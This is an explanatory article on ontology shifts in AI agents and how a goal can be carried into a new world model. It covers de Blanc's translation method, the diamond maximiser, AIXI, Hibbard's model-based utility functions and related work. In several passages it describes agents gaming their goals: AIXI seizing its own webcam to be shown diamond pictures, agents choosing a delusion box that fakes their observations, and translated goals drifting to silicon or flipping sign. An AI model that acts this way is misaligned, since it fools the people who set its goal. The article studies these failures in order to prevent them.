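# Ontology shift and value transfer: whether a system that changes its concepts still cares about the same things

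## How a goal depends on the concepts it is written in

An agent that plans needs a model of the world, and its goal has to refer to things in that model. The agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables the model uses to describe the world. An ontology shift is a revision or replacement of that set, as when chemists stopped describing matter as indivisible atoms with weights and valences and began describing it as nuclei and electrons. After a shift, any goal written in the old terms needs translating into the new ones. Value transfer means carrying the goal across so that the agent still seeks the same things in the world. An agent can keep the old word for its goal and still end up seeking different things.

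*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for the situation in which an agent's original goal is no longer well defined in its new ontology. The agent cannot make plans towards the goal until it has resolved the crisis. Most of the writing on the subject comes from people who wanted to give a goal to an artificial agent that would learn more about the world than its programmers knew.

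### The diamond maximiser

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) set out the standard example. The task is to describe a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the difficulty of saying what people value, which a goal such as human happiness would raise, and unlimited computing power removes the practical obstacles. The remaining difficulty is the ontology identification problem: finding the things that a goal refers to inside a model that describes the world in other terms. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), discusses it at length in its entry *Ontology identification problem*.

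Suppose the programmers know about atoms but nothing about nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as a token with an integer for its type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A state is one complete arrangement of tokens. A utility function U gives each state a number for how good it is. The programmers can define U in one line as the number of type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens.

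Then the agent runs some experiments and discovers nuclear physics. Its better model has protons, neutrons and electrons in it and no token of type 6 anywhere. U accepts arrangements of atoms as its input, so it returns nothing for an arrangement of nuclei. The obvious repair is a translation, a map φ that takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one. In this case φ puts a carbon token wherever the new state has a nucleus with six protons, and a bond wherever two nuclei share electrons in the right way. With O₀ for the old ontology and O₁ for the new one,

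A utility function U : O₀ → ℝ assigns a number to each state in a system's old ontology, O₀, so it can't be applied directly to states in a new ontology, O₁. Given a map φ : O₁ → O₀ that translates each new state into an old one, the system can evaluate new states with U ∘ φ : O₁ → ℝ, where (U ∘ φ)(s) = U(φ(s)).

Suppose that in a new state, a thousand six-proton nuclei each share electrons with four others of their kind. φ maps this to an old state with a thousand carbon tokens, each bonded to four others, and U assigns that old state a value of 1,000. φ maps new states to old ones, the reverse of the order in which they were discovered, because U is defined only on old states. De Blanc also applies φ and then U, but he lets φ return probabilities over old states as well. The value of a new state is then the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. The next section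 covers his algorithm for finding φ.

The formula guarantees very little, because any φ, even one that translates the new model's silicon into carbon tokens, yields a well-defined utility function on the new ontology. An agent can keep a label and still lose the goal it was used to express. The integer 6 is a label, and if the agent renumbers its object types when it rebuilds its model, 6 might now tag silicon. Silicon crystallises in the same lattice as diamond, with each atom bonded to four others. If the new model still stores objects as tokens with bond lists, the old line of code will run without an error, return believable counts and steer the agent towards making silicon crystals. Conversely, a learned model might file diamond as category 803,844, to take a number from Arbital, and an agent with the right φ would go on making diamond.

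### Where the need for transfer arises

An agent may revise its own model, as in the story above. New physics is the clearest example, but according to Arbital's entry, the trouble is likely to start much earlier, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its beliefs about what diamonds are.

Even if nobody's understanding of physics changes, a designer may write a goal in concepts that differ from those the system has learned. The programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still not know where the learned model's numbers represent it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a list of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the problem formally. The goal refers to atoms, but the world model is a Turing machine (an arbitrary computer program) paired with a record of inputs and outputs. The open questions are how to score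 such a model in terms of atoms, and for which kinds of world model this is possible. Locating atoms is harder in a program that simulates quantum physics than in one that simulates atomic physics, because the goal's ontology then fails to match both reality and the program's format.

Finally, a system may pass its goal to a successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it acts on. One difficulty is how the successor can respect the goals of something that is less intelligent, open to manipulation and "not even using the right ontology". Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to an adult who is trying to help a toddler and can see that the toddler's picture of the world makes no sense. They add that, for an embedded agent, building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different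 from keeping its own goals the same over time.

The formula applies equally to all these cases, since each needs a φ, but they differ in who can inspect which ontology. An agent revising its own model can compare both ontologies. A designer can read O₀ but mostly cannot read O₁. When a successor replaces an agent, only the successor understands the new ontology, and its goal is the one in question, so the predecessor has to trust a translation it could not have made itself.

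### Four kinds of shift

What a shift does to U depends on how the new states line up with the old.

In a refinement, every new state falls inside exactly one old state, while an old state may split into several new ones. The discovery that carbon nuclei can have six, seven or eight neutrons refines the chemist's ontology in this way. The map φ from new states to old ones is therefore an ordinary function, and U ∘ φ gives the same value to all the new states that came from the same old state.

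Merging is the reverse case, in which the new ontology has one state where the old had several. Classical atoms are individuals, so swapping two carbon atoms produces a different state. In quantum mechanics, there is no such difference between two carbon-12 atoms in the same internal condition. This doesn't matter to an agent that counts diamond, because U gave both old states the same number. But if the goal were to keep the particular atoms in a grandmother's ring bonded as diamond, one new state would correspond to old states worth 1 and 0, and no single-valued φ could preserve both values. The agent could average them, take the lower, or use some other fact, such as the ring's history, in place of the atoms' identity. Each option gives a different utility function on O₁, and nothing in the old U determines which one to choose.

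The new concepts may also cut across the old ones, so that neither scheme refines the other. Nineteenth-century chemists ordered the elements mainly by atomic weight. Sorting by the number of protons cuts across that order. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 have different weights but the same number of protons, while carbon-14 and nitrogen-14 have almost exactly the same weight but different numbers of protons. Suppose the old goal gives one point for every atom of weight 12, and the new model records only protons. A six-proton atom then corresponds to weight 12 with a probability of about 0.99, the natural share of carbon-12, and a φ that returns probabilities gives the atom a value of about 0.99. That figure is right for carbon dug out of the ground but wrong for carbon enriched in a heavier isotope, and an agent pursuing U may well change the mixture itself. If the new model also records neutrons,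 the shift becomes a refinement, because the number of protons plus neutrons is close enough to the weight. So cross-cutting concepts damage a goal only when the new model no longer records the distinction that the goal relied on.

Then there are concepts with no counterpart at all. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston, and no state of modern chemistry contains any. Two things can happen to an agent whose goal was to collect it. If φ still sends each new state to some old state, only never to one with phlogiston in it, then U ∘ φ is perfectly well defined and constant, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action to any other. If φ has no value for the new states, U ∘ φ is undefined, and this is the crisis that de Blanc had in mind. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics with the task of keeping a region of space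 at a given temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Replace its ontology with a quantum one and atoms are no longer clearly defined objects; the new ontology may not refer to them at all. (Temperature itself carries over rather well, as a later section explains.)

People go through something similar. Arbital's entry describes a person who reads that there are only atoms and the void, and then wonders how the universe can have room for love or for people. On this account, the person's desires are about people as basic objects, and a picture made of particles contains no such objects. This is speculative as psychology, but it shows that a concept can seem to have lost its counterpart when the person has only failed to find it. People do exist in a world of atoms, but the distressed person lacks a mapping φ that locates them there.

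### Why a refinement still needs a decision

In a refinement, φ is a function, so U ∘ φ is well defined, but it gives the same score to things that differ only in ways the old ontology left out. The old ontology had one kind of carbon. In the new one, a diamond may consist of carbon-12, which is stable, or carbon-14, which has two more neutrons and decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,730 years. Because φ drops the neutron count, U ∘ φ scores carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamonds of the same size equally.

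Nothing in the old goal says that they are equally good. Before the discovery U put a value on carbon as it came, and in living matter only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. Leave the other isotopes aside, write ε for that share, and let V be a candidate utility function on the new ontology. If carbon as it came was worth 1 per atom, the old goal requires only that

(1 − ε) · V(carbon-12) + ε · V(carbon-14) = 1.

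Composing U with φ sets both V(carbon-12) and V(carbon-14) to 1. Other values also satisfy the equation. V(carbon-14) could be 0 with V(carbon-12) slightly above 1, or V(carbon-14) could be a million with V(carbon-12) a millionth below 1. Indifference between the isotopes is therefore one choice among many, and an agent that composes U with φ makes that choice even if nobody notices.

In a diamond made wholly of carbon-14, an atom counts as diamond only while it and its four neighbours are all still carbon. After one half-life, each of the five has an even chance of having decayed, so about one atom in 32 would still meet the definition. This matters to an agent that wants diamond to last, but not to one that wants the largest amount of diamond tomorrow. Under Yudkowsky's definition, diamond that lasts is worth more, because utility is the total time (strictly, the spacetime interval) that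 carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others over the history of the universe. Decay reduces that total, so an agent that can predict it would build with carbon-12. The definition also settles which isotopes count as carbon by including any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons", which works well provided that the person writing the definition already knows about neutrons.

Arbital's entry compares this with a question that people take more seriously. Someone who values persons, and then learns that minds consist of parts, has to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has many of the parts (a frontal cortex of a certain size, empathy, means-end reasoning) but lacks recursive language. Even if the facts about the chimpanzee are clear, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities requires deciding how much chimpanzees count, and people bring in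 a very wide range of considerations when they argue about that. The entry proposes first working out how an agent would recognise carbon-12 as what it used to call carbon if there were no other isotopes, and then how it would spot borderline cases and ask about them. Those cases fall under what later literature calls model splintering, which has its own section below.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, and that people keep their values when physics changes because those values are not defined at the low level. This fits what happened in the twentieth century, when quantum mechanics did not make people stop caring about their children. But it covers only changes in low-level models, and they say in a note that they would also like an account of what happens to values when high-level models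 change, as in the chimpanzee example. Researchers also have no agreed formal account of how an agent moves between levels of description. Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other, so an agent with a high-level goal and a low-level plan has to translate between them constantly, even when physics stays the same.

### Goals over percepts

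One way to avoid this problem is to write the goal in terms that never change. An agent may revise its beliefs about atoms, but its sensors still give it the same type of signal. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind. It considers every program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, drops those that disagree with its experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Because AIXI maximises only rewards, what happens inside q matters only through its outputs, and the goal doesn't need to be translated when one q replaces another.

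The drawback of defining a goal in terms of an agent's inputs is that the agent then cares about the inputs themselves. According to Arbital's entry, if AIXI is asked for pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it those pictures. De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

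Ring and Orseau made this worry more exact, as Hibbard (2012) reports in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They imagine a delusion box, a device that lets the agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, below 1, that it can earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box, if real, delivers a reward of 1 at every step. Declining it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice once P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.8 without the box will choose it once it is about 83% sure the box exists, and it can become surer than that by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They apply to goal-seeking agents as well as reward-seeking ones, provided that the goal is a function of observations.

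Percepts can also change, because a system's sensors can be replaced. De Blanc's formal setting assumes a fixed set of possible sensor signals, and he lists sensor replacement as an open problem. A successor with different cameras would not share the set of signals in which its predecessor's goal was written, so the goal would still need to be translated.

### The agent that never abandons its ontology

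A deeper objection is that a properly designed agent never undergoes an ontology shift. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it will ever consider. Evidence moves probability among these hypotheses but never adds a new one. If the programmers defined the utility function over all these hypotheses, it applies unchanged for as long as the agent runs. On this view, de Blanc's agent faces a crisis because of its odd design, which has it replace one ontology with another.

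The objection is right about the mechanics. What follows depends on how wide the class of hypotheses is.

Arbital's entry describes AIXI-atomic, an agent with a narrow class of hypotheses. Each one is a universe of classical atoms, so the agent's utility function can count diamond in all of them directly. The actual universe is quantum-mechanical, but the agent has no hypothesis in which this is true. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits its experiments is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The utility function still applies to this hypothesis, but it counts the diamond outside the simulation, in the atomic universe that houses the imaginary computer. Nobody can say what such an agent would do, but its behavior will have little to do with diamonds as its makers understood them, even though it has kept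 its ontology and its goal.

Adding quantum universes to the prior does not help if U returns a constant on them because they contain no carbon tokens. When an agent compares two actions a and b, it sums P(w) · [U(w, a) − U(w, b)] over all the universes w that it considers. A universe adds nothing to this sum if its probability is zero or if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. So if an agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, and U is constant there, its choice depends only on the other universes, which it gives a total probability of one in a million.

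A wide hypothesis class such as AIXI's, which includes every computable environment, contains the true physics. But its hypotheses are programs whose parts are unlabelled. The agent knows only what a program's output means, because the output has to match the webcam signal. One program might predict the signal by tracking atoms. Another, in a deliberately extravagant example from the same entry, might simulate a different universe where an advanced civilisation predicts the signal as a pastime, and any record of real diamonds would be somewhere in its members' thoughts. A utility function over this class has to identify diamond separately in each program, so the ontology identification problem recurs across a great many ontologies instead of two.

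In his paper, de Blanc expects that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmer would write the utility function U for one she understands and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. With this fixed prior, the translation happens earlier, but the programmer still needs a way to do it.

A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so simple, the commenter says, that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agrees won't work for any goal worth having. A serious design would let the agent learn from experience what a word refers to. The agent could repeat the process by which it first learned what "programmer" means under the new physics, but more likely its beliefs about the referent would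 adjust along with its other beliefs, with no special step. This seems correct as a criticism of hand-written utility functions, and it also rules out a crude picture in which the agent forgets everything it knew about carbon when it discovers the proton. But the design then depends entirely on the learning process, and experience that fixed the referent well enough before the shift may not settle which isotopes count after it. Asking the programmers in doubtful cases helps only as long as the agent can find them. The entry imagines an agent that cannot, because its goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields.

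### Matching a description to a learned model

Hibbard worked out a proposal between these positions: the goal concerns the world, and the agent learns the terms in which it describes the world. From its history h of actions and observations the agent infers the most probable program q for its environment, the one that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is again the length of the program. It then computes utility from the internal states z of that program:

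u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Observations still matter, as evidence about z. They are no longer what the agent is trying to obtain.

The designer cannot refer to anything in the agent's learned model, q, by name, because the goal has to be written before the agent has learned q. Hibbard instead uses a specification, which might consist of text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions, and an algorithm that matches it to structures in the model. In his first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v, and can use a delusion box to overwrite both observations. Its utility is 1 when a certain action variable equals "the environment variable that is not observed", which is r, and 0 otherwise. Writing "r" in place of that description would not identify the variable, since the learned model has its own variables and, as Hibbard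 notes, behaves the same whatever they are called.

The example works because so few models fit the evidence. The observations mostly repeat a seven-step pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations of values, so the model needs a third variable to track the position in the pattern. Hibbard's search through 1,458 small rule sets found only the true rules, in two versions that differ in the order of two inputs. The description then fits exactly one variable in the model. The agent doesn't use the delusion box, because it can infer the hidden variable only by observing the other two. In a second example, where the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe, using the box would cut its long-run average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

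Hibbard shows this by example and does not claim to prove it for a general class of agents. He notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it loses this reason for leaving the box alone. The more serious limit for value transfer is that he assumes an algorithm for matching specifications to the model but does not describe one. A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and then the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a better match. As the agent learns, the specification may also come to match a different structure than before. He thinks designers who know the physical world can write specifications good enough to avoid this, much as people keep track of their mothers while their understanding of the world improves.

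Diamond shows how much the wording of a specification matters. The description "things bonded to four similar things" also fits silicon. Arbital's entry considers rerunning such a description each time the agent's representation changes, and suggests a fuller one: objects made of six smaller things of one sort, six of another and six of a third, with each object bound to four of its own kind in a tetrahedral pattern. If the smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons, this excludes silicon, whose common form has fourteen of each. It also excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons but fits Yudkowsky's definition.

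## Translating a utility function by matching two models

De Blanc's method starts from two complete models of the same world, an old one with a utility function and a new one without, and looks for the mapping φ between their states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible. A new state that responds to every action much as some old state did is given the old state's value. The designer doesn't have to describe what she wants, as she does in Hibbard's method, which relies on an algorithm to find what she described in the learned model.

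### Two models and two maps

The method applies to finite state models. Such a model has n hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the state reached. A transition matrix Tˣ for each action and a sensor matrix A specify the model completely. The entry in row i and column j of Tˣ is the probability that x takes state j to state i, and column j of A lists the probability of each reading in state j. The old ontology O₀ has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new ontology O₁ has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must use the same actions and readings.

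As a matrix, φ has n₀ rows and n₁ columns, and each column lists the probabilities of the old states for one new state. If U is a row of numbers, U ∘ φ is the product Uφ. De Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the labels on the states make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states leaves every transition and sensor probability unchanged, φ should be such a matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. The last requirement is the one that matters in practice. De Blanc expects it to apply because two models of the same reality should each resemble that reality, and therefore each other.

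### Scoring a pair of maps

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old ontology with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ (read from right to left), should be close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The readings should also match, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

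Closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If p makes one outcome certain, D is just −ln of the probability that q gives to that outcome: 0.69 for a probability of one half, and infinity for a probability of zero. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The method then searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

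Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The last two terms follow the prose of de Blanc's paper rather than its printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in those places. The matrices in the printed products have mismatched dimensions. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so the product φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined.

A commenter in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (jimrandomh, 2011) asked why the paper uses this divergence, given that D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) differ, and wondered whether an agent using it would change ontologies erratically. The asymmetry is between a model and its approximation. Swapping the old and new ontologies, and φ with φ⁻¹, does not change the total. The choice of measure still visibly affects the result, because an infinite penalty for ruling out something true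 pushes the search towards translations that hedge.

### A corridor with one cell too many

In the paper's worked example the agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it in place. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end, and everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

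| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map back, φ⁻¹, came out as follows:

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
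| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A step left from new cell 5 shows how the scoring works. φ maps new cell 5 to old cell 4, the old model moves the agent to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The new model gives new cell 4 probability 1, so this column's score is −ln 0.715, or about 0.34. The scores for all the columns add up to about 6.9, nearly all of it from moves rather than sensor readings.

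The even split of the middle cell comes from the infinite penalty. If φ sent the middle cell wholly to old cell 2, a step left would lead to old cell 1, and back to new cell 1. The agent would actually have moved to new cell 2, so the prediction would give the true outcome zero probability. Sending the middle cell wholly to old cell 3 fails in the same way for a step right. If φ puts a weight p on old cell 2, the two predictions give the true outcomes probabilities of 0.715(1 − p) and 0.715p, and their combined penalty is lowest at p = ½.

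The agent's goal in the paper is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent keeps walking to the right end. De Blanc considers only this goal, which is about the easiest to carry over because the sensor directly detects whether the agent has achieved it. A goal of standing anywhere between the ends carries over just as well: (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0), where 0.999 differs from 1 only because of rounding.

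Suppose instead that the agent wanted to stand in the second cell. Then U = (0, 1, 0, 0), and

Uφ = (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0).

The middle cell now has half the value of the second, which changes what the agent does. The agent has no action for standing still, and away from the ends every move takes it to another cell, so in the old corridor it could be in the second cell at most every other step. Pacing between cells 1 and 2 and pacing between cells 2 and 3 were equally good, each worth ½ per step. After the translation, the first is still worth ½ but the second is worth about 0.75, so the agent now has a preference between them that its old goal did not contain.

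Whether the half is reasonable depends on what the goal was for. If the agent had valued being further right, with U = (0, 1, 2, 3), the translated values would be (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3), and a value halfway between its neighbours is just what one would want for the middle cell. With the second-cell goal it is harder to say what half a success would be. The agent is in no doubt about where it is. The 0.503 records how well a cell fits into a model that had no place for it, and composing with φ treats this number as if it were a probability of having reached the goal. (A later section takes up whether an agent ought to average in this way.)

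De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so translating to the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting information. This holds for the old cells, since cells 2 and 3 return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. But the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, less than its probability of returning as either cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355), because the old ontology cannot represent the agent being in the middle.

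### Where structure cannot choose

The corridor has a lot of structure to match, but a lamp in a sealed box has little. The agent can leave the lamp as it is ("stay") or flip its switch ("switch"), and its sensor reading is the same whether the lamp is lit or dark, so A = (1 1). The agent wants the lamp lit, so U = (1, 0). For "stay", T is the identity matrix I. For "switch", T is X, the matrix that swaps the two states. The new ontology also has two states, with the same matrices T and A.

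If φ and φ⁻¹ are both I, each model reproduces the other perfectly and the divergence is zero. The same is true if both are X, since XIX = I for "stay" (two swaps cancel out), XXX = X for "switch", and (1 1)X = (1 1) for the sensor. Divergence is never negative, so no other pair of maps can do better than these. But UI = (1, 0) and UX = (0, 1). Under the swap, an agent that wanted the lamp lit will work to keep it dark, and the divergence does not penalize this.

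This result follows from de Blanc's first condition, which forbids φ to use labels. I and X are both isomorphisms, so each meets all three conditions. The silicon example in the previous section shows why it makes sense to ignore labels, but the lamp's two old states differed only in which one the programmer had called "lit".

The same thing happens in larger models. Let σ be any rearrangement of the old states that leaves all the old transition and sensor probabilities unchanged. Replacing φ with σφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹σ⁻¹ then leaves the score unchanged too, because each σ either cancels or permutes both sides of a comparison in the same way. The score therefore cannot distinguish U from U rearranged by σ. It determines the translated goal only if the original goal gives equal value to the states that σ exchanges, and in the two-state model only indifference does so. The corridor has no such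 rearrangement except the identity, because its left and right ends respond differently to the two actions. Even with the sensor blanked out, the identity is the only solution with a score of zero when the four-cell corridor is matched to an exact copy of itself.

An approximate symmetry can also cause trouble. Suppose the box clicks with probability 0.51 at each step when the lamp is lit and 0.49 when it is dark, and the new model has the same probabilities. The correct translation still has a misfit of zero, but the swap has a misfit of only about 0.003. The best translation that de Blanc found for the corridor had a misfit of 6.9, so misfit in some other part of a larger model could easily outweigh the one difference the goal depends on.

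An agent would usually have information that the two sets of matrices don't contain, including its history and beliefs. A chemist who adopts the nuclear model knows which nucleus belongs to what she used to call a carbon atom, because she reached the new model by studying the atoms in the old one. An agent that kept a record of how it built O₁ out of O₀ could use that record to determine φ, or at least to break ties. If it was 90% sure before the shift that the lamp was lit, and carried that belief into the new model, it could match the more likely state in the old model to the more likely state in the new one.

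### Limits of the search

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject for discussion. The method covers only finite state models, and he says it is not tractable for large ones. A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so φ between two such models would have about a trillion entries. Hill climbing can also stop at a local optimum. He leaves open what to do when the two models use time steps of different lengths, when they are continuous, or when the agent's sensors or motors change.

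He is also unsure whether the method should treat doubt about which model is correct separately from doubt about which state the world is in. He suggests that one might instead use a single model in which only some states have utilities, and have the agent generalise from those to the rest. Another commenter in jimrandomh's thread thought that trying to find an algorithm was doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The lamp example supports part of this complaint, because both translations are already optimal and a faster search would not help.

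### Matching with a single linear map

Two years before de Blanc's paper, Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, had published a closely related method with better computational properties. Their subject was transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task to do better on another. Both tasks are Markov decision processes: the agent sees the state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. A homomorphism between two such tasks is a map on states that preserves transitions and rewards. Sorg and Singh let each state of the new task map to a probability distribution over states of the old one, which makes their map the same kind of object as φ. In the notation used so far, it has to satisfy

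φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for every action x,

so that acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. The expected old reward must also equal the new reward.

There is no map back, so these conditions are linear in φ. Minimising the squared error is then a convex problem, and a standard solver finds a global minimum in polynomial time. Sorg and Singh tested this on a binary counter that gives a reward when its lowest three bits are all zero. They matched counters of up to sixteen bits (65,536 states) to the three-bit version in minutes.

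The half value in the corridor does not depend on using Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the four outer cells go where de Blanc's φ sends them and the middle cell has weight p on old cell 2, the squared error in the moves is 4p² + 4(1 − p)², which is also smallest at p = ½. On the lamp, however, the linear version does worse than de Blanc's. The identity, the swap and every mixture of the two satisfy its conditions exactly, including the even mixture, which gives both states a value of ½ and leaves the agent with no goal. De Blanc's second map rules out the even mixture, because no map back can be accurate once φ has blurred the two states together. If both of his maps are the even mixture, the quantity he minimizes is about 5.5. The lamp fails Sorg and Singh's algebraic condition for their solution to be unique, which is that the matrix of constraints must have full column rank.

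They also consider an agent that translates the value of each action, which already includes the rewards it expects to collect later, instead of the utility function. They prove that if the conditions hold exactly, the translated values are never too low but can be too high, by an amount that grows with how far φ is from mapping each state to a single counterpart. This happens because the old values are calculated as if the agent takes the best action in every old state, while an agent in a state that corresponds half to one old state and half to another has to choose a single action for both. An agent can avoid this error by translating U and then planning again in the new model.

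The main obstacle to using Sorg and Singh's method for value transfer is that it assumes the new task already has a reward, while an agent in an ontological crisis lacks a goal for its new ontology. They note that the matching can use some other feature of the task instead of the reward. It could use sensor readings, which would make the method close to a one-way, least-squares version of de Blanc's.

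Later work on such maps has mostly studied problems where the reward is given. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compresses a large decision process into a small one and uses a probability distribution to map each abstract state back to the original states, much as φ⁻¹ does. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, map the expected discounted time an agent spends on each state-action pair. They derive a finite set of linear conditions that guarantee a proposed map is valid, and show that in a special case the map yields a soft homomorphism of Sorg and Singh's kind. Their definition requires both models to have the same number of states, which excludes the corridor, and they leave the search for a suitable map to future work. They also prove that the transformed model can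 allow behaviour that corresponds to nothing in the original, so its best value may be unachievable in practice.

All these methods start with states and then assign values to them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions that order, proposing that an agent's state representation and its reward both emerge from its goal, each depending on the other. If that is right, de Blanc's score leaves out something relevant, because U plays no part in choosing φ. A matching that took the goal into account could accept a poor fit among states the agent doesn't care about to get a better fit among those it does.

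### Rewards defined by experiments

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, cites de Blanc's problem and avoids it by using rewards that apply automatically in every ontology. A state in a model is an abstract label, so Kosoy attaches rewards to "instrumental states" instead. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe from then on, for every way it might act. Even two models with nothing else in common both predict observations, so the agent can work out the instrumental state for a state in either model and look up its reward.

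The reward has to be a continuous function of the instrumental state, and a 50:50 lottery between two such states has to be worth the average of the two. Kosoy proves that a reward meets these conditions exactly when some experiment that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the experiment's start. Unlike with the goals over percepts in the previous section, the agent can receive the reward without performing the experiment. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent that wants paperclips works the levers of a closed box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the metal inside but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins the metal. The agent therefore has to leave the shutter closed to keep its paperclips, even though it cannot see them.

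The lamp's two states lead to the same observations whatever the agent does, so they are one instrumental state, and the goal of having the lamp lit is not allowed. Kosoy gives a similar example, in which two hypotheses assign different rewards to states that no experiment can tell apart. The best policy differs between the hypotheses and no evidence could favour either, so an agent cannot learn what to do. Kosoy compares valuing such a difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing in the world.

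This excludes some goals that de Blanc's method can handle. In a corridor with a blank sensor, every cell predicts the same observations, so no instrumental reward can favour the right end, although matching the corridor to a copy of itself transfers that goal. It also creates a problem when the agent is destroyed. If the agent observes nothing afterwards, all the possible worlds after its destruction have the same reward. A bodyguard robot would then be unable to value the survival of the person it died to protect. Kosoy discusses several repairs, each with its own drawbacks. Like de Blanc, Kosoy keeps the agent's actions and observations fixed.

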